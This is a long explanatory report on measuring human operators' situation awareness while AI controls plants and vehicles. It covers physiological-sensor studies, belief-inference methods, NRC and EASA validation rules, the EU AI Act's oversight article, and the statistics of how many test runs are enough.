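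EEG follows changes in brain activity within a fraction of a second. According to *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, fNIRS is slower but locates activity well and tolerates movement. Heart rate variability takes longer still because it needs a run of beats. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive beat-to-beat gaps. If three gaps last 800, 850 and 820 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −30, and RMSSD is about 41 milliseconds.

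None of these signals shows the tank's level or what the operator believes it to be. To get an SA score from them, researchers have people wear the sensors in a simulator and answer freeze probes. They then calculate features of the signals before each freeze, such as average pupil size over the last 20 seconds, and fit a model that predicts the probe score from a weighted combination of these features.

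With hundreds of features and only a few hundred scores, some combination of features will fit the scores by chance. Researchers therefore test the model on data they left out of the fitting. They often report the result as Q². As with Kirlik and Strauss's skill score, 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than using the average score every time.

### Looking at a value and understanding it

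Eye tracking has the best record of these methods. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review of 25 studies in which eye movements had the most reliable association with SAGAT and SART. Few of the studies used EEG, and their methods varied. Heart and skin measures responded to workload and stress, but the evidence that they reflected SA in particular was mixed. Some studies had fewer than 20 participants, and only a minority combined physiological signals with an established SA measure.

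Moens and colleagues note that researchers have used eye tracking mainly for level 1, perception. An eye tracker records where operators look but not how they interpret what they see. If two operators look at the 62% on the screen for three seconds, it records the same thing for both, even if one accepts the figure and the other wonders why it doesn't fit the flow readings.

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* used the time drivers spent looking at parts of a head-up display as a measure of SA when no takeover was involved. The paper acknowledges that a long look may also mean the item is hard to process, so a confusing display could score better than a clear one.

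Gaze records are better at showing that an operator probably lacks a piece of information than at showing that the operator understands it. An operator who has not looked at the flow meters all day can't have read the disagreement from them, although a colleague may have mentioned it.

### Six sensors and 91 questions

Smith and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of whether such signals can predict probe scores (journal version published April 2026). They had 31 people aged 20 to 38, most of them not pilots, work on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation of cockpit work. The participants watched dials and warning lights, tuned radios, balanced fuel between tanks, and took over the steering when an autopilot failed.

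Each person worked for 24 minutes, with a freeze every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each of the 12 freezes, they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level of SA, drawn at random from a bank of 91. For example, they might have to say whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank's fuel was increasing (comprehension), or whether the tank would go outside its limits within 30 seconds (projection). Participants wore sensors for EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance.

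The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty, averaged them over three successive freezes, and then compared several ways of using the sensors.

| Sensors in the model | Q², perception | Q², comprehension | Q², projection | Q², total SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in a single model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, as separate models whose predictions are combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
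| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

As a check, Smith and colleagues shuffled the SA scores 50 times, so that scores and signals no longer matched, and refitted the six-sensor models each time. None of the refitted models did as well as the originals. They conclude that the signals carry information about SA, but say their single-model predictions may not yet be useful in operations. They also note that the EEG electrodes took the longest to attach and that movement easily disturbs the EEG signal.

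Part of the error comes from the probes. People answered about 81% of the questions correctly, and someone with a constant 81% chance on each question would still vary by about one correct answer out of six from freeze to freeze. No sensor can predict that variation, so the researchers averaged three consecutive scores at a time. But neighbouring averages then had two scores in common, so an average held out for testing could share scores with those used for training. If a signal drifted slowly during the session, this overlap may have made the predictions look better than they were.

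### Does the model work on someone new?

All 31 people contributed data to both the training and the test sets. The model might therefore have learned to recognise people who usually score well, rather than moments when someone's SA rises or falls.

The same team tested this in a second paper, *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), by leaving all data from some participants out of the training. The table gives the average size of the errors, in standard deviations of the SA score.

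| Level of SA | Error when the person's data were in the training set | Error when they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| Comprehension | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| Projection | 0.69 | 0.92 |

If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.80. The models did slightly better than that for people they had been trained on and worse for new people. Adding background information about the operators improved predictions for new people, but the team still concludes that monitoring SA depends on training data from the individual.

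Judging from the published statistics, differences between people account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in these scores. If that also holds for the scores in the first study, a model with no sensor data could reach a Q² above 0.5, higher than any figure in the earlier table, just by predicting each person's usual score. If the shuffling test mixed scores from different people, it can't rule out this explanation, because it would also have removed the link between people and their usual scores.

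The signals may still be useful within one person. To test this, researchers could subtract each person's average and check whether the sensors predict what remains. Employers would need this result because they want to notice when a usually well-informed operator has lost track of the situation.

Predicting SA remained difficult even when models only had to classify it as high or low. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from 31 people doing the same kind of task. Its models beat every baseline for perception and comprehension. For projection, they did not significantly beat a rule that always gives the same answer, although projection had been the easiest level to predict on a continuous scale. EEG was again the most useful sensor, followed by eye tracking.

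### Brain signals while monitoring automation

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, used the same task battery at three levels of difficulty and included a condition in which people only monitored automation. They recorded fNIRS from 24 people and EEG from 29; 18 people provided both. All participants completed every condition, answered SAGAT probes and rated their workload.

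SAGAT scores were about half as high during monitoring as during active work, which adds to the evidence that passive monitoring can reduce SA. The difference was far larger than in the Idaho experiment, where nearly everyone scored close to the maximum.

Festa and colleagues found that an EEG engagement index from the back of the head predicted SAGAT scores even after they controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between people. This is better evidence of a link with SA than a simple correlation because it addresses the most obvious alternative explanations, but it is still an association among the people tested. In their summary of the results, they give no error for predicting a person's SA and mention no test on people whose data were not used in training.

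The study's 76% accuracy is for using EEG to distinguish active work from monitoring, not high SA from low SA. If the four conditions supplied equal amounts of data, always answering "active" would be right 75% of the time, so whether 76% is a good result depends on how the researchers balanced the data. In a plant, the software already records whether the operator or the automation is in control.

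The fNIRS signal predicted task performance but did not correlate with SA. An earlier study was more encouraging. In *Assessing Situation Awareness Using Single- or Dual-Location Functional Near Infrared Spectroscopy*, Bracken, Winder and colleagues (2023) showed driving clips to 22 students and 22 army personnel and asked what hazard was about to occur. They used fNIRS to predict who would answer correctly, with 65% accuracy among the students and 71% among the army personnel. Anticipating one hazard in a clip is a much narrower task than tracking several systems at once, so the method may not work as well for the broader task.

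### Effort, stress and awareness

An operator's heart may speed up because the plant is in trouble, because the operator has finally understood the problem, or because a manager has walked in. Sensors that respond to effort and arousal can't easily separate these cases. In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same two sensors to assess both workload and SA in 30 people watching displays. If the same change in a signal can indicate either one, interpreting it requires other evidence.

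An experiment's design can hide this confusion. Smith and colleagues included either nine or 18 events in each trial to produce a range of SA scores. A busier trial could change both the operator's brain activity and their SA. A model could then predict SA fairly well by detecting how busy the operator was, but fail in a plant where operators lose SA during quiet periods.

In *Windows into the mind*, a paper on brain and body measurement in aviation, Hamann (2026) also identifies unresolved problems with the validity and reliability of these assessments and warns that using them may be harder than it seems.

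### Is the driver ready to take over?

Researchers have tried to estimate a person's readiness from sensors most often in automated driving. In Level 3 automation, the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, as *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* explains.

Much of the earlier work studied where drivers looked. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers supervising hands-off automation look less at the centre of the road and less often at areas that matter for safety. Other researchers then tried to predict SA during takeovers from eye data. Smith and colleagues observe that some of the resulting models left out at least one level of SA.

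Recent studies often predict the takeover itself. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined pupil size with the duration of fixations and rapid eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover. They used this "SA-related score" to study reaction time. The score gives more weight to measures that vary a lot and overlap little with one another, so the weights don't depend on whether drivers knew what was on the road. The researchers also had to discard 60 of their 168 trials, which would be a serious failure rate for a safety system.

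In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) used a wider set of sensors. In a simulator, 38 drivers took over from automation when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Before the takeover, they had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

With no second task, manoeuvres took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian but only nine seconds for the crash. The conversation and the memory task did not significantly change these times. But timing started when the driver first moved the pedals or wheel, so it left out the time the driver took to notice the hazard and decide what to do. That period is probably the most relevant to SA, which the researchers did not test with probes.

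Several internal measures fell when drivers had a second task, although researchers usually expect them to rise. With the memory task, drivers rated their mental demand at 2.7, down from 3.9 with no second task, and had about two skin responses instead of five. Blood oxygen in the front of the brain was also lower in some second-task conditions. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency is itself demanding, and that drivers may have neglected the second task to watch the road.

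These explanations are plausible, but some of the signals should be treated with caution. The number of skin responses per minute did not differ significantly, so the lower count may partly reflect shorter recordings. Average RMSSD was about 195 milliseconds, several times what is usual for healthy adults. The wrist sensor may have missed beats, and the researchers' filter rejected recordings only if successive gaps between beats differed by more than 2.5 seconds. They also excluded nine people's fNIRS data because of a collection error.

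Research on takeovers has moved from tracking gaze alone to using several sensors at once, but it has not yet produced a dependable signal that the driver understands what is happening on the road. Azimi and colleagues recommend that cars account for the type of hazard and warn drivers earlier or more urgently about pedestrians. A driver who is ready to steer around a stationary car may not be ready to predict what a pedestrian will do.

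### Working out what a person could have seen

Another approach estimates what a person now believes from a record of what information was available to them and when, rather than from bodily measurements. In the cooling plant, the software could log that the operator opened the tank page ten minutes ago, when it showed 72%, and has not opened the flow page today. It would then infer that the operator believes the tank was at 72% and has no direct knowledge of the flow readings.

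Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built such a system for a household robot. The robot keeps two maps of the objects in a house, one of what its camera has detected and one of what it estimates the person believes. When the robot detects the person, it estimates which way they are facing and what path they have taken since it last saw them. It then works out which objects were in their field of view and not hidden by a wall, and updates the second map. If an object moves while the person can't see it, it stays at its old location on that map.

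In the test, a simulated person returned to a house where most objects had moved and walked through it for about a minute while the robot followed. The robot estimated where the person believed each object to be, and was off by about 0.35 metres on average. The simulator caused part of this error, since the system was off by up to 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved.

The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same rules as the robot. Real people overlook and forget things, and draw their own conclusions. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that nobody has yet collected real people's answers to SA questions in a realistic home or workplace. They ran the system on a physical robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation. Their work covers only level 1 SA, knowing which objects are where.

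The approach can still identify a particular fact that someone is missing, which makes it possible to help. In a demonstration, a language model chose which misplaced objects to mention to someone about to cook or clean. With the most cautious method, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Another method found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. In a control room, the first method would leave operators uninformed more often, and the second would interrupt them more.

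| | Physiological sensors | Inferred beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What the method needs | Sensors on or near the person, and probe scores from that person | A record of what the person could see, an accurate model of the situation, and rules for what people notice and remember |
| What it produces | A general score, or one for each level of SA | A list of facts the person probably has right, has wrong or has never seen |
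| Typical error | Treating workload, stress or a personal trait as a change in SA | Assuming that people notice everything in view, and missing what they hear or work out |
| Test against people's real answers | Yes, but with poor results for new people | Not in the 2026 household study |

Belief inference can find facts that the AI has right and the operator lacks, but it can't find an error they share. The drifting sensor shows why this is a serious weakness. Kolb and colleagues' robot uses its own map to fill in its estimate of what the person believes, so a mistake in the map can pass into the estimate. If the cooling plant's AI used the same method, it would infer that an operator who looked at the screen believes the figure is 62%. That would match the AI's own estimate, so it would find nothing to correct. An operator who suspected a leak would appear to be wrong.

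A log of what the operator has not seen avoids part of this problem. If nobody has opened the flow page, the software can report that without knowing the tank's level or deciding which instrument is right.

### Errors passed on from the training scores

A model trained on probe scores reproduces their errors, including any caused by taking the answer key from the display. Even with an accurate key, the training runs have to include false readings, or the model will have no examples of an attentive operator who is wrong.

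Self-ratings cause a different problem. In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, Richardson, Kintz and colleagues (2025) had ten people supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated adviser, which gave wrong advice in four of each person's 15 trials. They report a Q² of 0.74 for predicting the SA of people whose data they left out when fitting the model's weights. This looks much better than Smith and colleagues' results for new people.

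However, the model predicted SART ratings, so it may have detected confidence rather than knowledge. The test was also less strict than it appears, because the researchers left each person out when calculating the weights but used all ten people's data to choose the model's 29 predictors. They acknowledge that this could bias the result. Each person's ratings also stayed fairly stable from trial to trial, so with only ten people, a model needs to match only a few usual ratings to do well.

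A model can estimate SA from video instead of wearable sensors, but it still needs good SA scores to train on. Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, filmed students treating a mannequin for an opioid overdose with drone-delivered medicine. Two experts rated the students' SA in 110 half-minute clips, and a model learned to predict the ratings from posture, position and movement. The model therefore learned to reproduce the experts' guesses about what the students understood. The researchers also set SA to zero at the start of each new event and filled in the values between ratings with straight lines, so some of the changes in the training data came from these rules rather than from the experts' ratings.

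### Monitored workers

Calibrating a model to each operator conflicts with privacy. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a useful model needs data from each operator, and they propose adding records of training, experience and sleep. Richardson and colleagues wanted to avoid personal data because of privacy concerns. They cite research in which construction workers were less willing to use wearable devices because they worried about sharing data with managers, and warn that acceptance may suffer most where performance affects careers.

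The risk is greater than with a record of review times, which Mitchell and colleagues already regard as surveillance. Heart and brain recordings can also reveal tiredness, stress or signs of illness, and an employer could take a poor SA score as evidence of poor work even if the model had only misinterpreted that person's physiology. Operators who expect this may try to look attentive, for example by glancing regularly at every instrument, which would weaken the link between gaze and awareness.

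A plant could reduce these risks by processing the signals on the spot, deleting the recordings after each shift and barring managers from using them in appraisals. It could also start with a log of which pages operators have opened, which reveals less about their bodies and is easier for them to check and dispute.

### What a reading can justify

At present, a sensor reading can justify a minor, reversible response. If an eye tracker shows that an operator has not looked at the flow meters for an hour, the system can prompt them to compare the flow with the level. If a camera shows that a driver is looking at a phone, the car can warn the driver earlier or, where it is safe, keep driving for longer before it hands over control.

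More drastic responses need far greater accuracy, because poor SA may be uncommon. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has inadequate SA for 5% of a shift, and that a sensor system flags 80% of those minutes and 20% of the rest. In 1,000 minutes, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190, so 83% of its warnings would be false. A few unnecessary requests to look at the flow meters do little harm, although operators will start to ignore them if there are too many. Locking the operator out of the refill valve could be disastrous if the operator knew about the leak and the AI had not detected it.

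A good sensor reading alone does not justify a handover, because the operator who believes the 62% may be alert, calm and looking straight at the screen. None of the experiments described here tested whether physiological signals can distinguish that operator from one who doubts the number. Missing data can't count as a good reading, because the sensors often failed even in laboratories.

When there is time before a handover, asking the operator questions is better than relying on sensors. The AI could ask what is causing the tank's level to fall and how long the pumps have left, and compare the answers with independent instruments. The handover interrupts the operator anyway, so the main objection to probes during real work, that they interrupt it, hardly applies.

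## What do regulators and test authorities require, and how much testing is enough?

Nuclear power has the most explicit procedure for deciding, before a plant starts up, whether its operators will know enough to run it safely. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms against NUREG-0711, a guidance document whose third revision dates from 2012.

The main test is integrated system validation, in which crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator to show that equipment, software, procedures and people together can run the plant safely. Before this test, the displays and controls are normally checked to confirm that they give operators what their tasks require and that they follow human factors guidelines.

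One aim of validation is to show that crews can do their work in time, with effective SA and an acceptable workload. The company applying for a licence also has to name its SA measures for each scenario. The NRC defines SA by how closely operators' perception and understanding match the plant's actual condition.

Under NUREG-0711, the applicant proposes a criterion for each measure and explains its basis, which can be any of four kinds. The document does not prescribe a pass mark or a method such as SAGAT.

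| Basis | What the applicant compares the result with | Example in the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A figure from engineering analysis | Operators recognise the need to refill the tank within five minutes |
| Benchmark | One existing system that counts as acceptable | Operators answer as many probes correctly as they did in the old control room |
| Norm | Many earlier systems | Operators do as well as those in ten similar plants |
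| Expert judgment | A standard set by specialists | Three engineers agree on what an operator must know at each freeze |

The applicant also labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. If a pass/fail measure reveals a problem, the applicant has to resolve it before the design can be accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain what went wrong. This choice matters more when a capable AI does most of the work. If only task performance is pass/fail and SA is diagnostic, the design can pass because the AI performs well, even if the operators understand little of what the plant is doing.

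The choice of scenarios partly guards against this. The NRC wants them to include failed sensors and automation, periods of monitoring an automatic system that matters for safety, and problems that the procedures don't fully cover. One of its examples is a leak inside a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The operator of the cooling plant faces a similar problem. The NRC also warns against choosing too many textbook accidents or scenarios that are likely to go well.

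The people who run the test must not have worked on the design. The crews should be typical of those who will work in the plant. The applicant should not pick its best crews, train crews on the test scenarios or reuse people from earlier evaluations.

### How one control room passed

Leitner and Miller (2022), in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*, describe a validation at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor with a fully digital control room. In 2019, six licensed crews each worked through two of four scenarios, for a total of 12 trials, with three crews per scenario. The scenarios ranged from normal operation to emergencies and were planned to last three to six hours.

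The team set its success criteria in advance, and the main one was task performance. The crew had to avoid making the situation worse, damaging major equipment or causing a relevant delay, and had to behave as expected at four to eight critical points. No serious error could go both unnoticed and uncorrected.

To measure SA, the team analysed the crews' briefings and status reports, and stopped the simulation three times per scenario. During these freezes, operators left the control room and used tablets to answer questions about their own and their colleagues' next tasks. They also had to identify the plant parameters relevant to deciding what to do next. Each parameter question had six options, three of which were correct according to three experts the team had consulted separately.

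A crew had adequate SA if at least one member was aware of the situation and able to act on it. Leitner and Miller call this shared SA, although only one member needs to have it. The rule is reasonable if the person who knows will tell the others, but it also makes a crew more likely to pass by guessing. If operators must pick three options, one operator who guesses has a 5% chance of getting all three right, while the chance that at least one of three guessing operators does so is 14%. If two right answers were enough to pass, these chances would be 50% and 88%. Leitner and Miller give no numerical pass mark, so the actual risk of passing by guessing is unclear.

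Like the questionnaire in the Halden experiment, the multiple-choice question tests whether operators know which parameters matter, not whether they know the current values.

SA caused more trouble than any other measure. Operators interpreted "next task" differently. Some gave a broad answer, such as raising power to 5%, while others named a single valve. Both could be right, but the team could not tell whether the operators understood their work in the same way. Moving a freeze slightly earlier or later could also change the correct answers. Leitner and Miller still judge the overall method very successful. The results helped the Finnish regulator decide that the plant was ready to operate, though that decision rested on much more than SA scores.

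### Reactors that seldom need their operators

New reactor designs make this approach harder to apply. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC human factors psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect operators to do little by hand in routine operation and to rely entirely on displays, without the sounds and vibrations that can reveal a fault. They warn that familiar problems such as lost SA and fading skills may get worse, and that long quiet periods may end in a sudden surge of work.

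Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, say that operators of such plants need new kinds of information to maintain SA. They cite an assessment of the NRC's guidance for adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to conditions such as the operator's workload. The assessment found the guidance sufficient for reviewing how people monitor such systems and detect failures, but insufficient for reviewing what triggers a change and how the operator's role then shifts. These are matters of teamwork SA, so reviewers have little guidance on the questions that are new. Morrow and Hughes Green also worked on this paper, so the two publications are not independent.

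In 2026, the NRC finalised Part 53, its licensing rules for advanced commercial reactors. Part 53 distinguishes plants that can deal with accidents without operators from those that need operators to respond. The accompanying guidance changes how closely the NRC reviews human factors. According to the October 2024 draft of the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans*, applying NUREG-0711 unchanged could make reviews disproportionate to the lower risk expected of new designs, and could miss what is unusual about them. Some of these reactors may have no traditional control room or no licensed operators.

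Under the draft, reviewers first describe the plant and people's role in it, then identify the features that may need a human factors review. They choose which of the applicant's activities to examine and which standards to apply, and combine these choices into a plan. Validation is one of 12 activities they consider, so how closely they examine it may vary between applications.

It makes sense to demand less SA where less depends on it, as when a float switch refills the cooling plant's tank whatever the AI does. But this reasoning holds only while such safeguards work. Dickerson and colleagues point out that maintenance workers can disable a passive cooling system by leaving a valve closed. If a technician had isolated the float switch, the operator would again be the only check on the AI, perhaps without knowing it. Where safeguards are used to justify demanding less SA, tests should therefore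 check whether operators know when a safeguard isn't working.

### Military tests

Military programmes often have to maintain or improve SA, but Green and colleagues observed that they have no standard metric for it. The final operational test before a system enters service is the evaluators' last chance to find a problem. Green and colleagues say that measurement at this stage is inconsistent and rarely objective. It relies mostly on surveys, which they consider inadequate even for current systems.

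They want the requirement to be more precise. If a system is meant to improve SA, the requirement should state which level of SA it will improve and how, and the test should use objective measures to compare operators using the new system with operators using the old one. If a system might affect SA but is not designed to improve it, they think established self-ratings may be enough.

That exception is risky for AI. A tool that plans routes or sends routine messages may be bought to save labour but leave its users knowing less about the situation. Self-ratings are poor at revealing this because they tend to reflect confidence. Any system that takes over part of an operator's thinking should probably undergo the stricter test.

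Probes interrupt the realistic combat that an operational test is supposed to provide. Green and colleagues suggest adding an exercise of less than a day in which evaluators can pause the action and know the correct answers. They also tentatively suggest scoring reports that troops already have to make. Commanders list the facts they most need, and evaluators would record how many of these a unit reported, how accurately and how fast. Nobody has validated this method, and it could mislead when units use AI, because software could compile an accurate report that no one in the unit had read.

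In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) advise a US Army research laboratory on testing new aids for pilots of future helicopters, who will also direct small uncrewed aircraft. They recommend a range of realistic scenarios, including mentally demanding ones and "edge cases" near the limits of what the technology or the person can handle. They also recommend several complementary measures: results, how pilots reach decisions, pilots' own assessments, and physiological signals. Each kind of measure can mislead in a different way, so a conflict between them can reveal a problem that one score would hide. The NRC similarly expects applicants to find out why related measures disagree.

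Their report is contractors' advice, not Army policy. They also warn that several cockpit aids may each work well alone but give the pilot conflicting information. Tests of single products miss this problem, so evaluators need to test the aids together.

### The EU's AI Act and aviation guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each item can be turned into a test, but the tests in the table are not part of the law.

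| What Article 14 expects of the overseer | A possible test in the cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Ask whether the AI would detect a slowly drifting sensor |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Give the operator a wrong level estimate and record whether they check it |
| Interpret its output correctly | Ask what the AI's stated 95% confidence does and does not cover |
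| Decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output | Record whether the operator opens the refill valve against the AI's advice |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Ask what position the valves will take if the AI is switched off, then time the shutdown |

The second item is the easiest to satisfy formally. An operator can describe automation bias correctly after a training course and, an hour later, accept the 62% without checking it. Awareness of the bias is useful only if it changes what operators check, and a written test can't measure that.

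Article 14 does not specify a measure of awareness or a pass mark, but Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. The closest Article 14 comes to a numerical requirement is that, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This offers less protection than it seems to if both people look at the same misleading image.

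Providers have some time to work out their tests. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for those the Act lists by use, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

For aviation, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes close to requiring an SA measure. When a pilot and an AI system reassign tasks during a flight, EASA expects each to know the other's level of SA, but its suggested way of complying does not include a method for measuring SA.

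In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough. It suggests asking applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether their evidence covers edge cases. The paper contains no explicit SA test. It also says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The quality of that checking therefore matters, because a reviewer who approves everything would remove the need to test the tool without verifying its output.

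In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a version of the guidance that extends to systems with even less human involvement. It covers advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent.

### How many crews are enough?

None of these documents settles how much testing is enough. The NRC asks applicants to explain the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions and to allow a margin of error, but NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews. Papers from a nuclear industry workshop, published by OECD-NEA (2021), discuss what "reasonable confidence" in a validation means and how to justify acceptance criteria.

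Suppose eight crews each face one planted error in the cooling plant, such as the drifting sensor that misleads the AI, and all eight catch it. They might have been lucky. If crews miss such errors with probability p, the chance that n independent crews all catch them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight crews and a miss rate of 31%, that chance is 5%, so the result rules out only miss rates above 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

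| Runs without a miss | Highest miss rate that remains plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples with no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. At Olkiluoto, three crews attempted each scenario, so even if all three had succeeded, the failure rate could have been as high as 63%. The 12 trials can't simply count as 12 repetitions, because the scenarios differed and each crew took part twice.

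Testers need 59 runs without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%. If they decide beforehand to allow one miss, they need 93 runs, and if they allow two, they need 124. Even a good design with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing 59 runs without a miss. A company that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs a system with a miss rate well below the limit, or a larger test.

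Reaching 59 runs by testing the same crews repeatedly weakens the evidence, because a crew that has caught one drifting sensor will look for the next. Crews also differ, so eight runs by one crew are less informative than one run by each of eight crews. If eight crews do eight runs each and the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.2, the 64 runs provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones. If all 64 are clean, the upper bound is about 11% instead of 5%.

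Testers can learn more from a few crews if they measure how long recognition takes. In the cooling plant, operators have five minutes to recognise that they must act. Suppose eight crews take 2.5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 minutes. If recognition times follow a bell curve, adding 3.19 standard deviations to the average gives 4.7 minutes. Testers can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of crews would take less than 4.7 minutes, which is just inside the limit.

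This method depends mostly on the assumption that recognition times follow a bell curve. They often have a long tail, and some crews may never notice the problem. Eight crews are too few to estimate how long the slowest 5% would take. The method suits a fault that sets off an alarm better than one that the screen hides.

Testers also need runs in which the AI is right, with a limit on how often operators may override it there.

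### Failures too rare to wait for

Testers have to plant errors because waiting for real ones is impractical. Suppose the cooling plant has 100 faults a year and the AI misdiagnoses one in a thousand. A real misdiagnosis would occur about once in ten years, and collecting 59 would take about 590 years.

They can then multiply the AI's misdiagnosis rate by the crews' miss rate. If the AI makes one misdiagnosis in ten years, a 31% miss rate would mean an unnoticed misdiagnosis about every 32 years, and a 5% miss rate would mean one every 200 years. Whether eight crews are enough therefore depends on how often the AI goes wrong and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. Eight may be enough if the worst outcome is a warm factory, but not if people could die.

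Testers can estimate the AI's error rate without crews by running it through thousands of simulated faults. If it handles 2,995 without a mistake, its error rate on faults like these is probably below one in a thousand. But real faults may differ from simulated ones. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the rate at which crews miss planted errors also assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. The AI may make mistakes in the same confusing situations where people do badly, which would make the combined estimate too optimistic.

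Another difficulty is that people in a test expect trouble. The NRC notes that participants may try to excel because they know someone is observing them. An operator who sees an error in every other run is likely to check more than an operator who has seen none for years. Testers could hide the errors among normal runs, but if only one run in ten contained an error, they would need 590 runs to get 59 errors.

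An average miss rate across different kinds of error can also mislead. Suppose six of the 59 runs involve two automatic systems working against each other and the rest involve bad sensors. If crews catch everything, the average miss rate for this mixture is probably below 5%, but the rate for conflicting systems alone could be as high as 39%. Few companies will pay for 59 runs of every failure they can think of. They could concentrate on the failures that do harm fastest and that no other safeguard would catch, and use engineering to rely less on the operator for the rest. For the cooling plant, an independent float switch is likely to cost less than several hundred crew sessions.

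### After an update

Under NUREG-0711, the NRC reviews validation again when a change to a validated system affects operators' tasks, makes those tasks more demanding, or could interact with displays and procedures in ways that harm performance. Minor changes may not need this review. When operators switch to a new system, the tests should also cover habits from the old one that no longer fit.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear power. It covers a model's data, development, deployment and later monitoring, and combines automated tests with checks by people. Evaluation after deployment includes requalifying the model and periodically auditing how users work with it. Boring and colleagues suggest that a minor update to a proven model may need only limited tests to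 check that the model has not got worse.

Even a better model can cause problems for operators. A changed refill threshold could pass every automated test and still leave operators with the wrong expectations. The size of a software change is a poor guide to whether to retest, since retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. It would be safer to base that decision on how much the behaviour changes.

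Engineers could run the old and new versions through the same 3,000 simulated faults and compare how the two respond. If the responses differ in 40 faults, operators' expectations may be wrong in those 40. The testers can turn the most important ones into probes and scenarios and try them on operators who are used to the old version, because newly trained operators would not have the old habits that the test is meant to find.

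Testing a handful of crews this way still can't show that operators do as well as before. Testers would need about 75 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%. If the supplier updates the AI every month, no plant could do that much testing for each update. A plant could instead accept updates only once or twice a year, after testing them together, or let a new version advise but not move the valves until crews have practised with it. Urgent security fixes would need faster approval, with a check that they haven't changed the AI's decisions.

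### After a quiet year

Operators also change, even if the software doesn't. Validation takes place before the system enters service, with crews fresh from training whose performance has levelled off. After a year of correct level readings, they may conclude that checking the flow meters is a waste of time. A simulator session of a few hours can't reproduce that experience, so a result from before start-up is best treated as a measure of what operators can do rather than what they will be doing a year later.

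The NRC expects plants to monitor operations after a modification for problems with new systems and procedures. EASA wants authorities to ask how operators of AI systems will detect declining performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour. These checks could reveal that the AI has got worse, but are less likely to reveal that people have stopped checking an AI that still works well.

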